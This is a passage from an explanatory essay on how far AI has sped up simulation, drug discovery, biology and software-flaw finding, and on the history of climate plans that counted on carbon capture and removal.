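NeuralGCM, which Google published in 2024, combines the two approaches. It solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for small-scale processes such as clouds. It can stably simulate decades with a fraction of the usual computing power. When its developers raised the simulated sea surface temperature by one or two degrees, the atmosphere responded roughly as physical models would predict, but at four degrees it did not. They concluded that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

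One way around this is to train the network on physical simulations of a warmer world. It can then produce thousands of versions of the 2080s with little computing power, which helps estimate how often a rare flood might occur. But physical models differ on how much the planet will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide, largely because of clouds. A network trained to copy one of them reproduces its results faster but doesn't help us tell whether they are right.

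### Atoms and molecules

Chemists can create their own training data, which gives them an advantage over climate scientists. They use a method called molecular dynamics to see how a material behaves: they calculate the force on every atom, move each atom slightly and repeat. Each step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one billionth of a second takes about a million steps.

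DFT, the quantum calculation that researchers also use to predict crystals, is usually the most reliable practical way to get the forces. If each step took one minute, a million steps would take almost two years. A learned force model, trained on the results of many DFT calculations, might take a hundredth of a second per step and finish in under three hours. With ten times as many atoms, standard DFT takes up to about a thousand times as long, while a learned model takes about ten times as long.

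The speed lets chemists simulate atoms moving through a battery material for long enough to see something happen. But the model usually can't be more accurate than its training data, so it has DFT's errors as well as some of its own. Most training examples show atoms near their normal resting positions. In 2024 Bowen Deng and co-authors found that three widely used general-purpose models consistently underestimated the forces on atoms far from those positions.

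That matters because an ion crossing a battery has to squeeze past other atoms. How often it succeeds depends on the energy barrier E:

rate ∝ e^(−E/kT)

At room temperature kT is about 26 meV, so if a model puts the barrier 60 meV too low, the ions appear to move about ten times as fast as they should, and a poor battery material looks like a good one. Deng and co-authors could correct much of the error with a small number of extra DFT calculations. Climate scientists can't correct their projections for the 2080s in a similar way, because they have no measurements from that decade.

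### Agents that run the simulations

Setting up these simulations takes skill, and AI can now do much of that work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) announced a team of AI agents that runs molecular dynamics simulations from start to finish. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*. A user types a request, such as to find the melting point of an alloy. One agent builds the crystal, another searches the web for a suitable force model, and others write the input files, send the job to a computing cluster and fix errors.

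To find a melting point, the system holds half of the crystal still and melts the other half, then heats the whole thing until it is liquid. An AI model checks pictures of the atoms to see whether the first stage has left the crystal half solid and half liquid. If it hasn't, the agents change the settings and try again.

The team compared the agents with a human expert on gold, iron, titanium, silicon and two alloys. The energy holding the atoms together was identical for five of the six materials and differed by 0.018% for the gold-copper alloy. But the expert used the same starting structures and force models as the agents, and the team treated the expert's answer as correct. The test therefore shows that the agents can operate the software as well as an expert, but it provides little evidence about whether the simulations match real metals. Vriza and colleagues say that the choice of force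 model affects the results more than anything else and still needs human oversight.

Many groups are building similar tools, and *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (2026) cites more than a dozen. These tools should let far more chemists run simulations, including people who don't know when to distrust the answer.

PNNL, another American national laboratory, let a language model choose which alloys to simulate in a search for the strongest (PNNL 2025). After up to 50 rounds, the best result was a mixture of 71% iron, 25% chromium and 4% manganese, with a simulated strength of 18.7 gigapascals. Very strong commercial steels usually break at two or three gigapascals. Simulations like this typically stretch a tiny, nearly perfect crystal extremely quickly, whereas real steel has flaws where cracks can start. The simulation may still rank the alloys usefully, but before an engineer could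 design a bridge with this one, someone would have to make it and measure its strength by pulling it apart.

### Cells, organs and patients

Regulators accept simulations in place of some animal and human tests, usually for one narrow question at a time. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes, built by the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal trials of software that controls insulin pumps. Researchers could test the software on hundreds of virtual patients before trying it on a real one. Since 2014 the FDA has also allowed doctors to use a simulation of blood flow, based on a scan of the patient's heart, to help decide who needs a more invasive measurement. An international guideline on impurities in drugs allows companies to skip a laboratory test for DNA damage if two different kinds of computer prediction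 show no cause for concern.

Recent AI contributed little to most of these successes. The diabetes model consists mainly of equations for how sugar and insulin move around the body, and doctors can check it against blood measurements within hours.

In 2022 the United States stopped requiring animal tests for new drugs and allowed companies to submit evidence from computer models and human cells instead. In 2025 the FDA said it planned to phase out animal testing, starting with antibody drugs. Some of the replacements, such as human cells grown on a chip, are physical experiments rather than simulations and still take time. No regulator lets a company replace human trials of an ordinary new drug with simulated patients.

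A simulation of a whole cell could save much more time but is much harder to build. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several AI models that predict how a cell responds when researchers alter two genes at once. None did better than adding the known effects of altering each gene alone. Newer models may well have improved on that. Still, a cell has thousands of interacting genes, biologists don't have equations for most of what those genes do, and existing experiments cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

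### When does AI make a simulation better?

AI has helped most where researchers had many accurate examples of what they wanted to predict and could soon check the predictions. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Learned force models meet the first when chemists have enough computing power to run the DFT calculations, but checking the models against real materials takes laboratory work. Long-range climate simulation and whole-cell models lack good examples of the cases that matter most.

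A grid operator might want a simulation of how an iron-air battery will perform after ten years of use. AI has no archive of thousands of ten-year-old iron-air batteries to learn from, and checking the prediction directly would take ten years. AI could still simulate how iron rusts at the surface of an electrode and help chemists choose which designs to build, which could remove several rounds of testing.

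Advanced AI might not have to wait for an archive to build up, because it could write better physical simulations or run thousands of small experiments chosen to fill the gaps in the data. This is probably the best reason to expect more from simulation than current AI has delivered. The first results would still need checking against real batteries, and a simulation that had been right about one chemistry might be wrong about another.

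## How long does a discovery take to reach use?

A new medicine typically takes about 16 years to go from the choice of a target to approval, and trials in people take more than half of that time. So far AI has mostly sped up the work before the trials. Medicine is a good field for measuring how much this speedup helps, because companies and regulators record when drugs enter and leave each stage.

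### From target to approval

A target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that researchers want a drug to act on. Once they have chosen one, they look for a "hit", a compound that affects the target at all. They then alter the compound until it is strong and selective enough to test in animals and, if that goes well, in people.

| Stage | Typical time | Chance of passing | Has AI shortened it? |
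|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hit | 1 year | 80% | Yes |
| Turning the hit into a promising compound | 1.5 years | 75% | Yes |
| Improving the compound | 2 years | 85% | Yes |
| Safety tests in animals and cells | 1 year | 69% | Little so far |
| Phase I: safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% | No clear evidence |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% | No clear evidence |
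| Phase III: hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% | No clear evidence |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | No clear evidence |

The figures for the first four stages are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The rest come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group that analysed drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. Multiplying the last four percentages gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The chance of a project reaching the market, measured from the choice of a target, is under 3%.

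A promising molecule counts as an invention here only once it has been shown to work. That usually takes a Phase III trial, so most of the trial period is part of inventing the drug.

AI companies report large gains in the early stages of drug development. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic found that its model made parts of drug design about ten times as fast. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes a test of binders, proteins that stick to a target. In one setting, 40% of the AI's binders for a protein called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of people's entries in an earlier competition. The competitors probably had older software, which favors the AI in this comparison, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

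### What AlphaFold changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known AI tool in biology, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines which drugs can attach to it. AlphaFold compares the chain with related proteins from other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. A neural network trained on known structures uses such clues to predict where every atom sits.

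By 2021 biologists had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins by experiment, sometimes spending years on one. A year later Google DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million, made by its AI system AlphaFold. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, tried AlphaFold on a protein that is linked to liver cancer and whose structure nobody had measured. Within 30 days, after making only seven compounds, the company found one that bound to the protein. But it bound roughly a thousand times more weakly than a typical drug binds to its target, so the company still had to improve it.

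In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and co-authors compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that about a tenth of even the most confident ones had errors serious enough to mislead drug designers. Even a perfect structure would not show whether blocking the protein helps patients. Phase II trials test that, and most drugs that enter them fail.

### Rentosertib, seven years in

Insilico's rentosertib is probably the best test so far of how much AI can shorten a drug's whole timeline. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Patients often die within a few years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

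Insilico used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company settled on the molecule in February 2021, about 18 months after starting the search. The table above gives 4.5 years for the same work, not counting the choice of target, so AI seems to have saved at least three years.

The first volunteer took the drug in November 2021, and the first patient in the Phase II trial took it in June 2023. The trial mainly tested safety, and gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Side effects were somewhat more common on the two higher-dose schedules than on the placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

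The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest single dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The result is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse. But only 18 patients took that dose, and the margin of error was almost as large as the improvement (the 95% confidence interval ran from 11 to 186 millilitres).

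Insilico announced these Phase II results in outline in November 2024. It announced the start of a Phase III trial in July 2026 (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026), and in September it announced that the first patient in that trial had received the drug (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The first Phase III dose therefore came 22 months after the Phase II results, longer than AI had taken to find the target and the molecule.

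Nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, won American approval in October 2025, about three years after its Phase III trial began. At that pace, rentosertib could be on sale in late 2029, ten years after the search started, compared with the usual 16.

It could also fail. A drug called pamrevlumab slowed the same disease in a larger Phase II trial that lasted four times as long (103 patients over 48 weeks), but it did no better than a placebo in Phase III.

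### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of August. The first may well be zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that succeeded in Phase III in 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered.

In the most careful count, now three years old, Madura Jayatunga and co-authors found that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered human trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, or 88%, compared with the usual 52%. Of the ten that had completed Phase II, four succeeded.

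The Phase I result is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, although some of the companies also chose well-understood targets, which makes success more likely whoever designs the drug. The Phase II result is much weaker evidence. If each AI-designed drug had the usual 29% chance of success, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four out of ten would succeed.

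If both rates held up and success rates in the later stages stayed the same, about 18% of AI-designed drugs entering trials would win approval, more than double the usual share. Finding out whether the two rates hold will take dozens more Phase II results.

AI can also find new uses for old drugs, which is much quicker. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November. Doctors already knew the right dose and the main side effects, and factories were already making it.

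### Instant discovery or faster trials?

If AI reduced the first three stages from 4.5 years to nothing and everything else stayed the same, a successful drug would take 11.5 years instead of 16. AI applied only to those stages therefore can't make the process more than 1.4 times as fast.

Now suppose discovery takes as long as before but the trials get shorter. To use made-up but plausible numbers, a Phase III trial of 40 months might consist of 20 months to recruit patients, 12 months to follow the last of them and 8 months for preparation and analysis. AI could double the speed of recruitment by searching medical records for suitable patients, which would save 10 months. A biomarker is a measurement, such as a blood test, that shows early on whether a treatment is working. Using one could cut the follow-up from 12 months to 3, saving another 9. Together these changes would cut the trial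 to 21 months, roughly half.

If all three phases took half as long, the results would be:

| Change | Years from target to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 1x |
| Instant discovery | 11.5 | 1.4x |
| Trials half as long | 11.4 | 1.4x |
| Both | 6.9 | 2.3x |

Trials take 9.2 years and discovery takes 4.5, so halving the trials would save about as much time as eliminating discovery, and would still leave room for further gains.

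Better biomarkers have already sped up the approval of some drugs. In the 1990s the FDA began to approve HIV drugs because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood, so companies didn't have to wait to see whether fewer patients died. But relying on a misleading biomarker can kill patients. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming this would prevent sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. AI might propose many biomarkers, but each needs at least one long trial to show whether it predicts what patients care about.

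Reducing failures might matter more than either change. If a company tests five unrelated drugs for a disease, each with a 7.9% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is about 34%. Doubling the Phase II success rate raises that to 58%. Faster discovery doesn't improve these odds unless it also produces better drugs or frees money for more trials. A rare disease may not have enough patients for many trials at once.

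AI could plausibly help by choosing better drug targets. Eric Minikel and co-authors found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Finding such evidence mostly involves analysing data, which AI does well.

### An enzyme system with no known use

In other areas of biology, discoveries are already being made faster than they are put to use. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR.

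The agents studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20. One of the 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, has a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units next to the enzyme's gene. Each unit is about 200 letters long. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, and the sequences between them guide its enzyme to its target.

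*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell. The virus probably uses the repeats for something, but nobody knows what. The experiments did not show any gene editing.

CRISPR shows how long the remaining steps can take. Researchers first noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, showed in 2007 that bacteria use them to fight viruses, and edited human cells with CRISPR in 2013. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine in 2023, 36 years after the sequences were noticed. The new system shouldn't need that long, because biologists now have much better tools and know what to look for, but it may turn out to have no use.

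It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the discovery. Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The New York Times reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not trained on users' conversations and the company's biology team cannot read them.

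Outsiders can't settle this until they can compare Mestre's work with Anthropic's. But if he is right about what he found, the agents saved only the time he would have taken to publish the discovery, even if they made it entirely on their own.

### Thousands of flaws and a few hundred fixes

Software should be the easiest place to turn a discovery into something useful, since a programmer can send a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to find security flaws in important programs. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives these figures for 2 November, from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security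 firm VulnCheck:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed 4% of the valid flaws in the ledger. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since 8 September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

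The count from VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, makes the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic also tracks repairs that maintainers made without replying to its reports. Including these, Anthropic counts 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Neither VulnCheck's count nor Anthropic's includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have quietly repaired in their own products.

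Even so, finding the flaws has outpaced fixing them. Someone has to check that each flaw is real and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. Another six described real but minor flaws.

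KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller AI search and says it checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The company is describing its own product, but it makes sense that busy volunteers act faster on reports they can trust. AI that reliably checked its own findings and wrote good repairs could remove much of this bottleneck, probably in software first.

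### How the Covid-19 vaccines arrived in eleven months

The Covid-19 vaccines show that the later stages can be very fast. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had designed a vaccine by 13 January, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States authorised Moderna's on 18 December.

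This was almost a real-life case of instant discovery. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome and Moderna's authorisation, so an AI that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved two days. The vaccines came quickly because companies and governments did at the same time what they normally do in sequence:

- Companies overlapped the trial phases and planned each one before the last had finished.
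- They made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.
- Regulators reviewed results as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application.
- Governments ordered doses in advance, so companies had less to lose if a vaccine failed.

Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the US government spent $31.6 billion on mRNA vaccines between January 2020 and March 2022, mostly to buy doses. Governments also backed several vaccines because they expected some to fail. Some did, including CureVac's mRNA vaccine, which was only 48% effective in its main trial.

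The pandemic itself shortened the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 44,000 volunteers within months, then had to wait only until enough of them caught Covid-19. By mid-November there were 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which makes the vaccine about 95% effective. If infections had been a tenth as common, recording 170 cases would have taken roughly ten times as long. Researchers testing a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's can't get an answer that quickly, however much money they have.

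The two-day design also depended on decades of earlier work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it wouldn't set off a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers developed the fatty particles that carry it into cells. By 2017 a team studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies, and the vaccine designers used the same method. Lalani and co-authors traced $337 million of US government spending on such research over the 35 years before the pandemic, about 1% of what the government spent once the pandemic began.

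Advanced AI might do this kind of groundwork much sooner, and for many diseases at once. That could save far more time than designing the final vaccine faster. But the doses still have to reach people. At the end of 2021, a year after regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

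## What happened to earlier plans that counted on future technology?

Governments needed Covid-19 vaccines within about a year and got them. Climate plans cover decades and have counted on unfinished technology for more than thirty years, long enough to check how much of it became available.

### Five kinds of target

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson divide the history of international climate targets into five phases. They argue that each phase combined a new kind of target with new ways of modelling and a technology that made the target look affordable.

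Three terms come up repeatedly in this history. Carbon capture and storage takes carbon dioxide out of the exhaust of a power station or factory and puts it underground. Bioenergy with carbon capture does the same with the exhaust from burning or fermenting plants. This can count as carbon removal because those plants took their carbon from the air, while capturing carbon from coal only prevents new emissions. An integrated assessment model represents the economy, the energy system and the climate in one computer program, and is usually used to find the cheapest way to meet a target.

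| Phase | Target | Modelling | Promised technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Early climate models and the first integrated assessment models | Nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Scenarios of economic growth and emissions | Switching fuels, efficiency, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Models linking the economy to concentrations | Carbon capture, then bioenergy with capture |
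| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Models that work backwards from the budget | Carbon removal, mainly bioenergy with capture |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit the temperature | Models giving the odds of each temperature | Removal to reverse an overshoot, perhaps dimming sunlight |

Bioenergy with carbon capture was little more than a concept when modellers added it to their models. The models already included bioenergy and carbon capture, so combining the two was easy, as McLaren (2020) explains in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*. McLaren and Markusson think a technology's place in the plans depended less on what it could do for the climate than on how easily modellers could represent it.

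The paper doesn't accuse the modellers of bad faith, and it acknowledges that the phases overlap. Most of its national examples are British. One is a rule from around the time of the Rio summit that was meant to support both nuclear and renewable power. Britain completed only one more nuclear plant, and the paper counts this as a failed promise. But renewables later came to supply a large share of Britain's power.

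### Why a model puts the work off

Integrated assessment models discount future costs, meaning that they count a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. At a discount rate r, the present value of a cost t years away is

present value = cost / (1 + r)^t

Suppose it costs $100 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide now, or $300 to remove it from the air in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $300 has a present value of only $26, so a cost-minimizing model would include removal instead of the emission cut. Removal would stay cheaper until its future price passed about $1,150. At 2%, the $300 has a present value of $111, so cutting the emission now is cheaper.

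The idea behind this is sensible, because $26 invested at 5% grows to about $300 in 50 years, enough to pay for the removal. But it works only if someone actually invests the money and the removal technology exists by then. The models also typically leave out the damage the tonne does in the meantime.

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, tested the effect of the discount rate in a full model with a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Detailed models usually use rates of 5% or 6%, which most readers of a climate plan never see, while experts asked about long-term public decisions tend to suggest 2% or 3%. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2% raised the carbon price needed in 2020 from $21 to $55 a tonne and lowered the price in 2100 from $1,093 to $289. It also eliminated about 300 billion tonnes of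 net CO2 removal later in the century, equal to nearly eight years of today's fossil fuel emissions.

Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, found in two models that the amount of net removal also depended largely on how they wrote the temperature target. A target that applies only in 2100 allows the temperature to exceed it in 2060 and come back down, which a limit that applies in every year rules out.

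A future technology may at first be only the cheaper choice, but delay makes it indispensable. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still meet its climate target, and it emits 40 billion a year. If cuts start at once, emissions can fall in a straight line to zero over 50 years. If they start ten years later, only 30 years are left, and after twenty years only ten. After 25 years the full amount has been emitted, and only plans that include carbon removal can still meet the target. McLaren and Markusson argue that this is roughly what happened with carbon capture and then with carbon removal. Modellers first included them to save money, and later could hardly meet the targets without them.

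### Carbon capture since 2008

At their 2008 summit, G8 leaders, who represent a group of large economies, backed a goal of launching 20 large carbon capture projects by 2010. When the deadline came, five were operating, and all had started before the summit, according to Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target*.

The IEA's 2009 *Technology Roadmap* was more ambitious. Its plan had 100 carbon capture projects by 2020, capturing about 300 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and 3,400 projects by 2050. These numbers came from a cost-minimising model, in which halving emissions cost 70% more without carbon capture.

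Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) lists 113 projects in operation at the end of July, six years after the IEA's date for having 100. Together they can capture only 68 million tonnes a year, less than a quarter of the amount planned for 2020, and they may capture less than that. Carbon Brief's *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?* puts the share of fossil fuel emissions captured at under 0.2%.

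Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, found that 88% of planned carbon capture capacity between 1972 and 2018 never came into operation. For power stations, the figure was over 90%. Early American plans for nuclear plants, which are also large, complicated and expensive, failed 45% of the time.

Kazlou and colleagues calculated that the plans announced by 2022 would bring carbon capture capacity to 70 million tonnes a year in 2030 if plans kept failing at the past rate. That already looks too low, since 68 million tonnes of capacity are now operating and companies are building another 56 million. The researchers' upper limit was 370 million, which would require twice as many plans and half the failure rate. The typical scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C assumed 900 million.

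This was mostly a failure to deploy the technology rather than to invent it. The IEA noted in 2009 that all stages of the process were technically available, although nobody had yet combined them at a large power station. Projects have often lacked someone to pay for them. IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) reports that banks lent more than $15 billion for carbon capture over two years, about 85% of it in the United Kingdom, where the government guarantees long-term revenue and takes on some of the risk. In the United States, a tax credit of $85 a tonne doesn't usually cover the cost of capture at a power station, and many such projects have stalled.

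Governments also allowed delay by letting companies build "capture-ready" coal plants, which had space for carbon capture equipment but didn't yet have any. The IEA warned that such plants save no carbon dioxide until somebody installs the equipment. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, so a promise to add capture may help it get planning permission and still be unfulfilled after the dates of several later targets have passed.

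### Carbon removal so far

Carbon dioxide removal is further behind. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) puts the current total at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5% of gross emissions. Nearly all of it comes from growing forests, and that amount has hardly changed since the mid-2010s. In the report's most ambitious scenarios, the total reaches 8.75 billion tonnes in 2050, while countries have pledged 3.6 billion.

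The newer methods, including machines that filter the air, removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025. The scenarios need far more:

| Year | New methods in the scenarios (million tonnes) | If 2025's total grew 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70 | 11 |
| 2035 | 360 | 59 |
| 2050 | 3,500 | about 9,200 |

Removal by these methods has been growing at about 40% a year. At that rate, it would fall far short of what is needed in 2030 and 2035 but be more than enough by 2050, though growth that fast rarely lasts 25 years. Edwards and colleagues say the new methods need to grow at a rate between those of solar panels and electric cars, the fastest-growing climate technologies so far.

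Short-term projections have also been poor. The first edition of the same assessment used company announcements to project more than 11 million tonnes for 2025. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, attribute much of the shortfall to a single American project to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants and pipe it to North Dakota. Local opposition, which better capture technology would not have resolved, stopped work on the pipeline until 2028.

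Direct air capture, the best-known industrial method, removed about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, which the world emits from fossil fuels in a little over a second. Bioenergy with carbon capture removed about half a million tonnes, all at three American ethanol plants. The largest paused for eleven months after fluid moved unexpectedly in the underground reservoir. The half-million figure may be too high, because some studies that count emissions from farming and land use find that such plants can emit more than they store.

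Scenarios vary widely in how much carbon removal they need. According to Land and Climate Review's *What does the IPCC say about carbon removal?*, the median pathway that keeps warming close to 1.5°C has 220 billion tonnes of negative emissions after the world reaches net zero, and some have more than 660 billion. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* estimates that after a very large overshoot, removal could take up 20–40% of all spending on the energy system from 2050.

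Defenders of these scenarios reply that the world needs carbon dioxide removal no matter how fast it cuts emissions, because emissions from some sources, such as farming and long-distance flights, are very hard to eliminate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, includes removal in every scenario that limits warming to 2°C. But its *CDR Factsheet* states that removal can't replace immediate, deep cuts. In the scenarios that Edwards and colleagues examined, cuts make up at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero.

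That is a good reason not to abandon carbon removal, but it doesn't justify the largest amounts, which mainly make up for cuts that came too late. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, so the world can meet the target only "from above", by removing carbon until the temperature falls again.

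### Did the promises cause the delay?

The record shows that promised technologies arrived late and that emissions cuts were slow. It is harder to show that one caused the other.

In 2016 the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". Klaus Lackner, a pioneer of direct air capture, and his co-authors objected that there was no evidence that it had delayed action. They argued that countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes to benefit from the others' efforts, and that this would happen even if nobody had thought of removal. They compared the technology to a life preserver, which is worth throwing even if it might not save the swimmer. In the exchange, reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), Anderson and Peters replied that scenarios without removal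 use much less fossil fuel. They compared relying on removal to letting someone jump into a torrent because you expect to invent a way of rescuing him.

Anderson and Peters are right about the modelled scenarios. Their evidence shows that the plans would have been stricter on paper, but not that ministers would have carried them out.

Experiments on the public have given mixed results. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and co-authors found that Americans who read about carbon removal saw climate change as somewhat less threatening, which weakened their support for cutting emissions. But Megan Austin and Benjamin Converse found little sign of weaker commitment in a series of experiments on climate engineering published in 2021. Reading a short text in a survey is also very different from running an energy ministry or a coal company, where the promise of removing carbon later might be worth a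 lot of money.

The delay is plausible but unproven, and its size is unknown, but it would be harmful if it happened. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021) describes a study by Neil Grant and co-authors, who modelled a world where people always expect large-scale carbon removal within ten years and never get it. That world exceeded its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, which added about 0.3°C of warming.

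Most models assume that carbon removal will definitely work. Grant and co-authors also ran theirs with a 10% chance that removal would fail, and with emissions cuts that had to be chosen before the outcome was known. The best plan for keeping warming to about 1.75°C then cut emissions by 70% during the 2020s instead of 30%. Removal still had a 90% chance of working, but the plan made larger cuts because nothing could make up for the lost decade if removal failed.

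### Solar power and other successes

The models that overestimated carbon capture also underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Rupert Way and co-authors collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate reduces the cost by about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

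A planner who trusted the average projection in 2010 would have built too little solar and probably counted on too much carbon capture. But waiting would not have made solar panels cheap, because their cost falls as more are made, and somebody has to buy them while they are still expensive. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954. Satellites were among the first uses, and later Japan and Germany paid people to put expensive panels on their roofs. Costs have fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number of panels made has doubled. At that rate, making a thousand times as many cuts the cost by about 90%.

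Governments have also required technology that wasn't yet for sale. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by 90% by 1975. Carmakers said this was impossible and won some delays, and the full limits took effect only in the early 1980s. But most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, which turns much of the pollution into carbon dioxide and water. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented one for cars in the 1950s, but it was useless in ordinary cars because the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Regulators therefore also made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel.

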